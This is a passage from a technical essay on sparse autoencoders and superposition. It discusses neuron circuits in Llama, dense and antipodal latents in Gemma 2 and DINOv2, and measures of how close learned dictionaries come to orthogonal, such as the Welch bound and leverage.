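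The method scores each unit by estimating how much its change in activity between the two sentences shifts the model's preference between the verb forms. The units with the highest scores form the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference that remains when all units outside the circuit are fixed at their average activity. Completeness is the share that remains when only the units in the circuit are fixed this way. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

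Circuits built from neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, although the outputs are just the neurons' activities multiplied by a matrix. Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis is the reason. They then switched to a scoring method called RelP, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation for the input at hand. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as circuits built from SAE latents. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so these circuits used fewer than one neuron in 2,000. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs did.

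In another experiment, the researchers gave the chat version of Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold for importance. The researchers hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the two neurons in the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. For most of the questions, changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

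### How both findings can hold

The results differ partly because the studies looked at different parts of the network. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity, and this vector generally has weight on all the stream's coordinates. A feature carried by one neuron inside the MLP therefore becomes a distributed direction in the residual stream. This can explain why small neuron circuits coexist with low Hoyer scores in DINOv2. It doesn't explain the correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet, which already involve MLP neurons, or the distributed atoms in the two one-layer models, which SAEs learned directly from MLP neurons.

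A small circuit can still use many neurons per feature. Suppose Llama stored whether the subject is plural as a single direction, with equal weight on 100 neurons in one layer. The direction would be distributed, since no one neuron would carry much of it, but a circuit of 200 neurons could contain all of it. The direction's Hoyer score would be 0.92, because 100 neurons are a small part of a layer with 14,336. In a layer of 768, the same 100 neurons would give 0.66. A distributed atom can thus be sparse relative to the size of its layer, and Arora and colleagues' result concerns that kind of sparsity.

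The neurons in their circuits are also often hard to interpret individually. One neuron in an agreement circuit responds to the English pronoun "it" and, with the opposite sign, to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds to plural subjects in English and, with the opposite sign, to what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. On sentences from a single English template, a neuron's other uses hardly matter, so the circuit can look easier to interpret than its neurons are. Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with latents across all kinds of text. One of the researchers rated samples without knowing which they came from, on a scale where anything above 8 was fairly interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

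The comparison with SAEs is also incomplete. Arora and colleagues took their SAE latents from the residual stream and from the outputs of the MLPs and attention layers. They did not train an SAE on the MLP neurons themselves, so we don't know whether doing so would produce even smaller circuits. Still, their results show that researchers should compare SAE circuits with MLP neuron circuits before concluding that neurons are a poor choice, which most earlier work on circuits had not done.

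### Whether distributed atoms are a departure

In their introduction, Fel and colleagues list atoms being spread over many neurons among the observations that are compatible with sparse coding. But in their conclusion, they count it among the ways in which DINOv2 departs from "a strictly sparse, quasi-orthogonal regime".

Their own definition supports the introduction, because a rotation R affects none of the definition's three conditions. If a = zD, then aR = z(DR), so the code z, the number of atoms and the angles between them stay the same. A dictionary and its rotated copy therefore either both satisfy the definition or both fail it, even if one has Hoyer scores of 0.9 and the other has scores of 0.2.

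The definition requires most atoms to involve more than one neuron. Two atoms on the same axis have an absolute cosine of 1, so quasi-orthogonality allows at most one atom per neuron to lie exactly on an axis. In DINOv2 that is 768 atoms out of 32,000, so the other 98% must combine neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe superposition this way, as giving each feature its own linear combination of neurons. A dictionary with only neuron-aligned atoms would be a counterexample.

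Superposition does not require atoms to be spread as widely as they are in DINOv2. A space of 768 dimensions can hold 32,000 nearly orthogonal atoms that use only ten neurons each. One construction arranges 730 of the neurons in ten columns of 73 and assigns an atom to each polynomial of degree two or less, calculated modulo 73. The polynomial's value at each column's number determines which neuron the atom uses in that column. Two different polynomials agree in at most two columns, so two atoms share at most two neurons. If each atom has equal weight on its ten neurons, no two have a cosine above 0.2. This gives 73³, or 389,017, atoms, each with a Hoyer score of 0.92.

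The scores near 0.21 in DINOv2 therefore reflect the lack of a privileged basis more than superposition. A network with no superposition, storing 768 exactly orthogonal features in a randomly rotated residual stream, would have similar scores. Low Hoyer scores are evidence against the older idea that each neuron stands for one feature, but they don't show whether DINOv2's features are sparse or nearly orthogonal.

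## Features active on most inputs, and pairs of opposite atoms

A latent is active on an input when its coefficient is not zero, and its density is the share of inputs on which it is active. The inputs here are tokens, so the densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number active per token. That average is eight in the DINOv2 dictionary, so fewer than 80 of its latents can be active on more than 10% of tokens.

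Some latents in DINOv2 and in language models are hundreds of times denser than the average latent. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs whose atoms point in opposite directions. The hypothesis, as defined, permits more of both patterns than one might expect, although they look like violations of it.

### Position in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues plotted how often each latent is active against its average coefficient when active. Most latents follow a trade-off in which those active more often have smaller coefficients. Three outliers fire across the whole dataset, with fairly small coefficients. They encode whether a patch lies at the left, right or bottom of the image.

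A latent can fire in every image without firing on every token. A latent for the left side, for example, could be active in every image but only on the patches at the left. Another latent fires on the cls token of every image and nowhere else, so its density is 100% counted by image but only 0.4% (1 in 261) counted by token. Hundreds of latents fire only on the four registers, which limits their density by token to 1.5%.

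DINOv2 probably has more dense features than the three counted. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in a batch, so a signal that is always present but weak tends to be dropped and may end up in the variance that the dictionary misses.

Fel and colleagues also tested for position information without using an SAE. They recorded activations from a million images at every layer and trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position. It was nearly perfect in the early layers and could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8 of 12, after which its accuracy collapsed. The classifier has one direction for each of the 256 patch positions. In early layers these directions span many dimensions, but by the last layers they span only a plane, where they form a smooth sheet. Averaging the activations at each position instead gave very similar results.

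Accuracy probably falls because neighbouring points on the two-dimensional sheet are too close together compared with the variation that comes from the image's content, so the late layers keep a patch's approximate position but not its exact one. Having only two dimensions would not by itself cause the loss. A linear classifier can pick the nearest of 256 points on a flat sheet, so two precise coordinates would be enough to identify the patch.

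The same information, such as a patch's position in an image, can be sparse in one layer and dense in another. If each position has its own direction, each direction is active on one patch in 256. If the network instead uses a horizontal and a vertical axis, both are nonzero on nearly every patch. Fel and colleagues compare the change across layers to the difference between place cells, brain cells that each respond at one location, and cells that encode a continuous coordinate. The comparison is loose, because a curved sheet can also span many dimensions without giving each position its own direction. But it shows that a feature's density depends on how the network encodes it as well as how often it is present.

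### Retraining without the dense directions

Dense latents are more common in language models, and for some time nobody knew whether they reflected the model or the SAE's training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Their figures imply that a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the model's last layer (layer 25), has between 105 and 125 dense ones. These dense latents are less than 1% of the total, but more than ten of them are active on an average token.

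For their main test, Sun and colleagues trained their own TopK SAE on layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, the new SAE should have learned about as many as before. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They ran the whole test with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

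At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues describe the result as "virtually no dense latents" in one place and "much fewer" in another. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that none returned in a similar test. Longer training did not remove dense latents, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

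Results from other layers also suggest that the dense subspace is a property of the model. Each layer has its own SAE, yet the dense latents of layers 10 to 22 span similar subspaces, as do those of layers 0 to 4. Randomly chosen non-dense latents span nearly orthogonal subspaces in different layers.

The retraining test therefore rules out the idea that an SAE produces dense latents whatever data it receives, but it does not show that the model has dense features. Suppose a model has 200 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, and their directions all share a component along some direction u. At least one of these features is active on 87% of tokens (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the activations have a component along u most of the time. Every feature in this model is sparse, but an SAE could still use a dense latent for u, and no dense latent would return if the SAE were retrained with u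 removed. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they can't yet distinguish these from dense features.

The control is also incomplete because it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance. Dense latents probably account for more of the variance, since they are active so often. A stricter control would remove non-dense directions that carry as much variance as the dense subspace. The subspace comes from the model, but the type of SAE affects whether it appears as dense latents. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, learn fewer dense latents than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

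The forum post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes an attempt to remove dense latents by penalising them during training. A commenter objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that really is dense, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. The retraining test supports this objection, at least for the subspace as a whole.

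### What dense latents encode

Stronger evidence for dense features comes from finding out what the latents do. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | What the latent follows | Test | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value | Sentence and paragraph latents mostly before layer 10; start-of-text latents throughout |
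| Context | The topic of the current passage | Over 75% of steered changes go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | How uncertain the model's next prediction is | Over 20% of the encoder's weight in ten directions that barely affect the output directly | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Initial letters | Possible next tokens that start with one letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share an initial | 114 latents at layer 25, of which 21 are dense |
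| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | About 0.8 for many latents in early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 | Usually one pair of opposite latents |

Position makes sense as a dense feature in text, as it does in images, because every token has a position. A model needs the token's position in the sentence to predict the full stop. The paragraph latents also seem to follow real paragraphs, because adding line breaks for formatting did not affect them.

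The entropy latents have the clearest mechanism. Before Gemma predicts the next token, it divides the activation by a measure of its size. Some directions have almost no direct effect on the next-token scores, but a large component along one of them makes the activation bigger. The division then shrinks the other components, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the component along each latent's atom with a constant. Doing this for one pair lowered the uncertainty, but much less when they held the divisor fixed. Some other latents in this class had hardly any effect, so the whole class may not share this function.

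The context latents stay active over long runs of tokens, but what they respond to changes from one text to the next. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether these latents affect the output, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair or the other. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where the first latent was active or those where the second was. For two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the changes in judgement went the intended way; about half would be expected to if the direction of the push made no difference.

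The judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when it compared them with passages from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the latents work like registers that track the current topic. However, a continuation will usually resemble its own text more than an unrelated one, so some of this gap would appear even if the latents did not track topics. Sun and colleagues also cannot rule out that each latent has a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

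The hypothesis, as interpretability researchers use it, assumes that a direction means the same thing on every input. A context latent with no fixed meaning would violate that assumption, which has little to do with how often the latent is active.

The principal-component class is small, even though minimising squared error might be expected to make an SAE's dense latents cover the directions of greatest variance. One pair usually covers the first principal component, but most other dense latents lie largely outside even the top five components. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove this pair or produce many more like it.

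The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and the labels of individual latents are less certain than the subspace. The workshop paper found that SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. A likely reason is that sparsity does not favor particular directions for features that are always active. Blending two rare features usually turns one active coefficient into two, which SAE training discourages. But if two features x and y are both active on every token, x + y and x − y reconstruct the activation just as well and usually need just as many coefficients. An SAE may therefore learn blends of dense features. This could be why the latents that track sentences are hard to separate from those that track paragraphs, although sentence and paragraph breaks also tend to coincide in the text.

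### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measure whether latent i has an opposite with an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) · cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ),

where Eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and Dᵢ is its atom. If another latent has both nearly reversed, the two cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two cosines of −0.95, for example, give a score of 0.90. A pair of near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found none.

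The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. Sun and colleagues saw the same trend at another layer of Gemma, in TopK as well as JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2.

These pairs follow from the requirement that coefficients be non-negative. Suppose a direction d carries a signed quantity, such as how far a patch lies to the left or right of the centre. An atom along d can represent only one side, so the SAE needs another atom along −d for the other. *AbsTopK* (2025) criticises standard SAEs for this, citing male and female or positive and negative sentiment as examples. It proposes keeping the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and letting them be negative, so that a single latent can cover both sides. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that each signed axis split in this way takes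 two latents instead of one.

An SAE could avoid the pair by moving its offset b to one end of the axis, so that every value lies on the same side. Dorrell shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. With the offset at 1, a single latent needs coefficients of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. With the offset at 3, one latent represents 4 and 5 while an opposite latent represents 1 and 2. The coefficients add up to 6, so a penalty on their sum favours the pair.

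When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median of the quantity. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is the minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of the median, and the optimal dictionary has two opposite latents. Dorrell proves that it never needs a third, even if some values form a separate cluster far from the rest. Since the offset is the median, neither latent in a pair is active more than half the time, which fits the range of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues give for dense latents. The proof covers a single quantity and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, whereas TopK and JumpReLU SAEs limit the number of active latents. An offset in the middle of the data can help those SAEs too, because values close to it need no latent.

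The left and right atoms in DINOv2 look like such a pair, and Fel and colleagues give left and right as an example of opposite atoms. If the bottom atom lies along a separate vertical axis, the three atoms span a plane, which matches the two-dimensional subspace found using the classifier. However, given Dorrell's result, one would also expect an atom for the top, which is not among the three.

### Two poles or two features

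An antipodal pair can also consist of two unrelated features, like the independent features that pointed in opposite directions along the same line in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Left and right, by contrast, are opposite ends of one feature, and no patch can be at both the left and right ends of the image.

The distinction determines what one should do with the pair. If the atoms are two poles, one can replace them with a single signed atom, since

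z₁d + z₂(−d) = (z₁ − z₂)d.

According to the workshop paper, the two latents are never active together, so merging them changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active coefficients, and it removes a cosine of −1 from the dictionary. Such a pair breaks quasi-orthogonality only because the SAE does not allow negative coefficients. But if the atoms represent unrelated features, merging them would hide one, and the overlap is real superposition.

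Paired latents would never fire together in either case, so the absence of joint firing does not settle which case applies. An SAE receives only the net position along the line. If two unrelated features of equal strength are both present, they cancel, and the position is the same as if neither were present.

A better clue is density, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Suppose two independent features are present with probabilities p and q and are either fully on or off. One latent is then active on a share p(1 − q) of tokens and the other on q(1 − p). The product of these shares is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both be above 25%. If both latents in a pair are denser than that, the features must depend on each other or vary in strength. The densest pairs in language models are therefore unlikely to be the kind that the toy models produced, though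 pairs that are rarely active could be.

The examples from DINOv2 are mixed. In one, Fel and colleagues show a pair of atoms for white shirts and black shirts, which are the two ends of a scale with grey in the middle. If both atoms also included a direction for shirts, they would share a component and could not be opposite. The pair therefore seems to encode the difference in colour, while other atoms encode the presence of a shirt.

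Another pair responds to vertical and horizontal lines, which are harder to treat as two ends of one scale. Orientation is circular, since rotating a line by 180° leaves it unchanged. If a network represents a line at angle θ as the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), vertical and horizontal lines are exactly opposite, and the two diagonals are opposite on a second axis. The pair would then be one diameter of a two-dimensional feature. Vertical and horizontal lines can also occur together, as in a window frame, unlike left and right.

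Fel and colleagues describe the number of nearly antipodal pairs as small but significant, and say that many have opposed meanings, but do not report how many. One way to find out would be to train an SAE with signed coefficients on the same activations, since pairs that are two poles of one feature should merge into single latents. Nearly antipodal pairs of unrelated features would also merge, so one would still need to examine the images. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies signed SAEs to DINOv2 and to Pythia-160M, a small language model, and notes that they effectively double a dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters.

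Searches that rank atoms by cosine similarity also miss opposite atoms. A search for atoms similar to "white shirt" would put "black shirt" last, behind thousands of unrelated atoms, even though both describe shirt color.

### A small dense part beside a large sparse part

Fel and colleagues describe DINOv2 as a mixture, with a few features that are always active alongside many that are active only on particular images. One can write this as

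a = uB + zD,

where B contains a few directions, u gives their coefficients and is non-zero on nearly every token, and zD is the usual sparse sum. The question is how much of the hypothesis survives this change.

Features that are active on most inputs are consistent with the formal definition, because its sparsity condition limits how many coefficients are active on each input, not how often any one latent is active. Even if the same three atoms were active on every DINOv2 token, the code would be no less sparse. These features do contradict the stronger informal claim that every feature is rare.

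A rare feature interferes with the reading of other features only occasionally, while a dense one does so on almost every token. An offset can remove the constant part of this interference but not the part that varies. One would therefore expect a network's dense features to be nearly orthogonal to its other features, much as they were orthogonal in the toy models.

Setting aside a few directions barely increases the overlap between the rest. If position takes up two of DINOv2's 768 dimensions, the typical overlap between random directions in the other 766 rises by about 0.1%. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and even if each of its roughly 125 dense latents at layer 25 took up a separate dimension, the overlap would rise by less than 3%. The large sparse part could then work almost exactly as the hypothesis describes.

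This argument assumes that the sparse atoms lie outside the dense subspace. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report measuring this. If many sparse atoms have a sizeable component in the subspace, they pick up interference on nearly every token. They would also overlap more with each other, because a small subspace has few mutually orthogonal directions.

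## How far learned dictionaries are from orthogonal

Any dictionary of 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions must have some overlap between atoms. To find out whether the DINOv2 dictionary has more overlap than necessary, one can compare it with the most orthogonal arrangement possible and with random directions. These two baselines have almost the same average overlap and differ mainly in their closest pairs, so a test of near-orthogonality has to measure more than the average.

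### The lowest possible overlap

Let D be a dictionary whose rows are c atoms of length 1 in d dimensions, and let M = DᵀD. The eigenvalues λ of this d × d matrix are the squares of D's singular values. They give the atoms' total squared length along each of d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction where that total is largest. Since every atom has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to c and their average is c/d, which is about 42 for the DINOv2 dictionary.

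The same eigenvalues determine the average overlap. If one adds up the squared cosines of all pairs, in both orders and including each atom paired with itself, the total is Σλ². Removing the c self-pairs and dividing by the number of pairs left gives

mean squared cosine = (Σλ² − c) / (c(c − 1)).

Because the eigenvalues have a fixed sum, Σλ² is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then c²/d. The root-mean-square cosine therefore cannot fall below

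√((c − d) / (d(c − 1))),

which is the Welch bound. It is also a lower bound on mutual coherence, since the largest cosine is at least as big as the root-mean-square. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a more general version, in which the same floor applies to the interference in any linear readout that returns 1 for its own feature.

For random directions the mean squared cosine is 1/d. The cosines follow something very close to a bell curve, and the largest of 512 million lies about six standard deviations from zero. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, the yardsticks are:

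| Yardstick | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.0356 |
| Root-mean-square for random directions, 1/√d | 0.0361 |
| Largest in the best arrangement that Fel and colleagues computed | 0.0659 |
| Largest expected among random directions | about 0.21, or 0.22 in absolute value |

A dictionary can reach the Welch bound on its largest absolute cosine only if every pair of features has the same absolute cosine. That is impossible here because, by a classical theorem, more than 2d lines in d dimensions can all meet at the same angle only if 1 divided by the cosine is an odd integer, and 1/0.0356 is about 28.

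The lowest achievable coherence is therefore somewhat higher, and researchers have to search numerically for a Grassmannian frame that reaches it. Some search methods work on the Gram matrix, the c × c table of inner products between atoms. *Fast Approximate Construction of Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2017) describes an algorithm that alternates between two corrections to this table. The first enforces structural conditions, such as ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. The second enforces the spectral conditions the table must meet for vectors in d dimensions to produce it. At DINOv2's size the table has about a billion entries. Fel and colleagues adapted a recent algorithm to run on a graphics processor, and it took six hours to find one solution, which had a coherence of 0.0659. This solution is an approximation, so a better frame may exist.

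### What the average misses

The root-mean-square cosine of random directions is 1.2% above the Welch bound, so an average overlap close to the bound doesn't show that a dictionary has learned an efficient arrangement. The random directions differ from the computed frame in the tails of the cosine distribution. About 7% of random pairs, or 35 million, have a larger absolute cosine than any pair in the frame.

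The average cosine can also stay low when some pairs of atoms are far from orthogonal. Suppose the 32,000 atoms form 16,000 pairs, with each pair pointing in a random direction and a cosine of 0.9 between its two members. Every atom then has a near-duplicate, but the root-mean-square cosine rises by only about 1%, because the near-duplicates make up just 16,000 of the 512 million possible pairs. The singular values also change little. The near-duplicates are visible in the tail of the cosine distribution, since random directions almost never produce a cosine above 0.22.

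Other departures from orthogonality barely affect the tails of the pairwise cosine distribution but appear in the dictionary's singular values. If every atom has a cosine of 0.2 with one common direction, this adds 0.04 to the cosine of each pair, so no single pair stands out. But the common direction then accounts for 4% of the atoms' total squared length, about 31 times the average for one direction.

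A useful comparison should therefore compare the full distribution of cosines and the singular values with those of a random dictionary that has the same number of atoms and dimensions. The sizes need to match because random dictionaries are themselves slightly uneven, and more so when they have fewer atoms.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel and colleagues found that the distribution of cosines between DINOv2 atoms has a flatter peak and heavier tails than the distributions for random directions and for the computed frame. Most atoms overlap only weakly, but a non-negligible share form tight clusters, and some pairs are nearly antipodal.

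The dictionary's 768 singular values decay sharply. In an ideal frame they would all be equal, and in a random dictionary of this size they would lie within about 15% of a common value. The decay shows that the atoms have most of their length in relatively few directions. This is weaker than Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the dictionary spans a low-dimensional subspace, which would require the remaining singular values to be zero.

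Fel and colleagues also say that the dictionary starts out random and becomes more coherent during training, moving away from the ideal frame. Their evidence is the comparison above, which uses random directions in place of the untrained dictionary. That would be reasonable for an ordinary SAE, but the hull constraint applies to this one from the first step, so its dictionary may have been coherent before training began. Plotting the cosines at several points in training would show how much of the overlap developed during training.

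The finished dictionary is further from the ideal frame than random directions are. It shows no sign of the even packing expected if DINOv2 arranged its features to minimise interference and the SAE recovered them.

### GPT-2 dictionaries

A similar measurement exists for a language model. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined public SAEs for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Each dictionary has 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the average eigenvalue of M is 32. They scaled the atoms to length 1 and calculated

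E = (d/c)M − I,

where I is the identity matrix. E is zero when the atoms are spread evenly. Its norm is the largest deviation of any eigenvalue from the average, as a multiple of the average.

The norm of E ranges from 10 to 55, depending on the layer. The main text and a figure caption both give this range for E. One sentence in the appendix gives it for M, but that cannot be right, because the largest eigenvalue of M cannot be smaller than the average of 32. An eigenvalue of M can fall below the average by at most the average itself, so a norm of E above 1 must come from the strongest direction, which therefore holds between 11 and 56 times the average squared length.

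For a random dictionary of the same shape, the strongest direction would hold about 1.4 times the average. The stable ranks of the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries described earlier can be converted to the same scale by dividing 768 by the stable rank:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Strongest direction, as a multiple of the average | Same for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TopK | 2,000 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
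| DINOv2, JumpReLU | 2,000 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| DINOv2, relaxed archetypal | 2,000 | 130 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, by layer | 24,576 | 11 to 56 | 1.4 |

All of these dictionaries are more uneven than chance. The hull constraint cannot explain this for the GPT-2 SAEs, which do not have it. But the archetypal dictionary is far more uneven than the others, so the DINOv2 spectrum may partly reflect the constraint.

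GPT-2 also shows how little one can learn from the average overlap. In its most even layer, the strongest direction holds 11 times an equal share, yet by itself it raises the root-mean-square cosine only from 0.036 to 0.038. In the most uneven layer, the strongest direction raises it to 0.080. The 0.038 and 0.080 are minimum values, since the other directions may be uneven too. A typical atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the strongest direction in the most even layer and 0.27 in the most uneven one.

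Franco and colleagues needed these measurements to study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much one token draws on another. A head compares two tokens by multiplying their activations through a matrix, and they ask when the main directions of this matrix, its singular vectors, line up with features. In their model, the alignment is exact if the head responds to a single pair of features and all features are evenly spread. They also prove an approximate version, but it applies only when the norm of E is below about 0.2 for both tokens. Even a random dictionary of GPT-2's shape exceeds this limit, with a norm of about 0.38.

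The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about GPT-2, but its features could still align with the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues took a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched the features along one random direction, and trained only the head. When the norm of E was close to the largest value in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75. This experiment tested only one kind of unevenness, and a dictionary with many tight clusters could behave differently.

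### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues made a broader comparison using 40 released matrices from five model families, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. According to their abstract, 24 are SAE dictionaries and 16 come from the MLPs of one hybrid model, where each direction is the vector a neuron writes to the residual stream. Elsewhere the paper describes all 40 as SAEs. If the abstract is correct, two-fifths of the matrices contain neuron output vectors rather than learned dictionary atoms.

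Their measure allows for the fact that a network need not read a feature with the feature's own atom. For each atom, they find the linear probe that returns 1 for that atom and responds as little as possible to the others. The sum of its squared responses to the others is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

hᵢ = DᵢM⁻¹Dᵢᵀ

is the atom's leverage. Leverage is low for atoms in crowded parts of the space and reaches 1 for an atom that a probe can read with no interference at all. The leverages always add up to d. The average interference is lowest when they are all equal, and its ratio to the Welch floor is

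R = d/(c(c − d)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − c).

Each of the three colour arrows has a leverage of 2/3, which gives R = 1. If instead two atoms in a plane point along the horizontal axis and a third points along the vertical axis, their leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R is 4/3. The two horizontal atoms interfere completely with each other, while the vertical atom shares its dimension with no other atom.

Seven random dictionaries, matched in shape to the released ones, had mean squared interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. All 40 released dictionaries had higher ratios than their random controls, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Even the highest is a modest excess, about 20% in mean squared interference or about 10% in root-mean-square terms. In small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained themselves, the ratio was between 18.6 and 32.3 when training minimised squared errors, and 1.0002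 when it minimised fourth powers of the errors.

They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of one model, using the same recipe as for the trained version. In all ten layers they compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. Fitting an SAE therefore adds a little unevenness, but most of the excess depends on what the model learned. Like the retraining test for dense latents, this control rules out artefacts that appear regardless of the data, but not those that need structured data, such as absorption.

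A low ratio is also weaker evidence of orthogonality than it seems. Four atoms in a plane, arranged as two antipodal pairs at right angles, each have a leverage of 1/2, so R is 1 even though the mutual coherence is also 1, its maximum. The ratio detects only crowding that affects some atoms more than others, so a dictionary in which every atom has one duplicate can still have an R of 1. Stretching or shearing the whole space also leaves the leverages unchanged, because the probes change to compensate. R can therefore be low even when the singular values are very unequal. The calculation takes seconds and requires only the atoms, so it would be easy to add to the DINOv2 results.

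### Whether the right angle is the right test

All the cosines so far use the ordinary inner product. Some researchers argue that there is no reason to prefer it for a network, and that features that look oblique under it may be orthogonal under a better one.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that the angles between a language model's features can change without affecting its outputs. A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with a fixed vector for that token, called an unembedding vector. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A and every unembedding vector by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between features. For example, the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, but the matrix with rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) turns them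 into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Since the scores are the same in both cases, the original angle seems arbitrary.

Hu and colleagues extend the argument to every layer, but it is less secure there because transformers normalise activations between layers. Gemma and Llama, for example, divide each activation by a measure of its ordinary length before passing it to a block. If one stretched the residual stream, those divisors would change by different amounts for different tokens, and no fixed change to the weights could compensate. The choice of A is therefore completely free only after the last normalisation. Before that, ordinary length affects what the network computes, although this does not prove that the network needs its features to be orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

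An alternative inner product replaces the ordinary x · y with xᵀSy for a suitable matrix S. The best-known choice is the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch introduced in 2023. They wanted orthogonal directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is masculine or feminine and whether it is English or French. In practice, they set S to the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. Hu and colleagues point out that this matrix describes a fixed set of output vectors rather than the activations inside the model.

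Their own atomic inner product starts from the dictionary. They require all atoms to be orthogonal and equally long, and prove that S must then be proportional to M⁻¹. This works exactly only if there are as many atoms as dimensions. For larger dictionaries they settle for approximate orthogonality and define representational atoms by three properties:

- Representability: the atoms rebuild every activation.
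- Sparsity: no activation needs more than K of them.
- Separability: the atomic inner product of any two atoms is at most ε in absolute value.

The atomic inner product of an atom with itself is its leverage, which averages only 768/32,000, or 0.024, in a dictionary like DINOv2's, with 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions. Two identical atoms could therefore have a product of just 0.024 and appear nearly orthogonal. To get a true cosine, one has to divide the product by both atoms' lengths under the atomic inner product.

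### Scores for representational atoms

Hu and colleagues combine sparsity and separability in one score, q*. It is based on a classical condition, μ < 1/(2K − 1), where μ is the coherence and K is the number of active atoms. When the condition holds, different sparse combinations of atoms cannot be confused with each other. Real dictionaries violate it in their worst cases, so q* is the highest quantile of coherence and sparsity at which it still holds. Hu and colleagues call q* stability, but it does not measure whether atoms recur across training seeds.

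In the first paper, neurons reconstruct the activations perfectly but have a q* of only 0.5%. Existing SAE dictionaries have a q* of 68.2% but explain only 48.8% of the variance. The researchers then trained larger SAEs with a JumpReLU threshold on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and report that these explain 99.9% of the variance with a q* of 99.8%.

A sequel, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compares several types of SAE on language models and image generators. On Gemma 2 2B with text from Wikipedia, the results were:

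| SAE | Variance explained | q* |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
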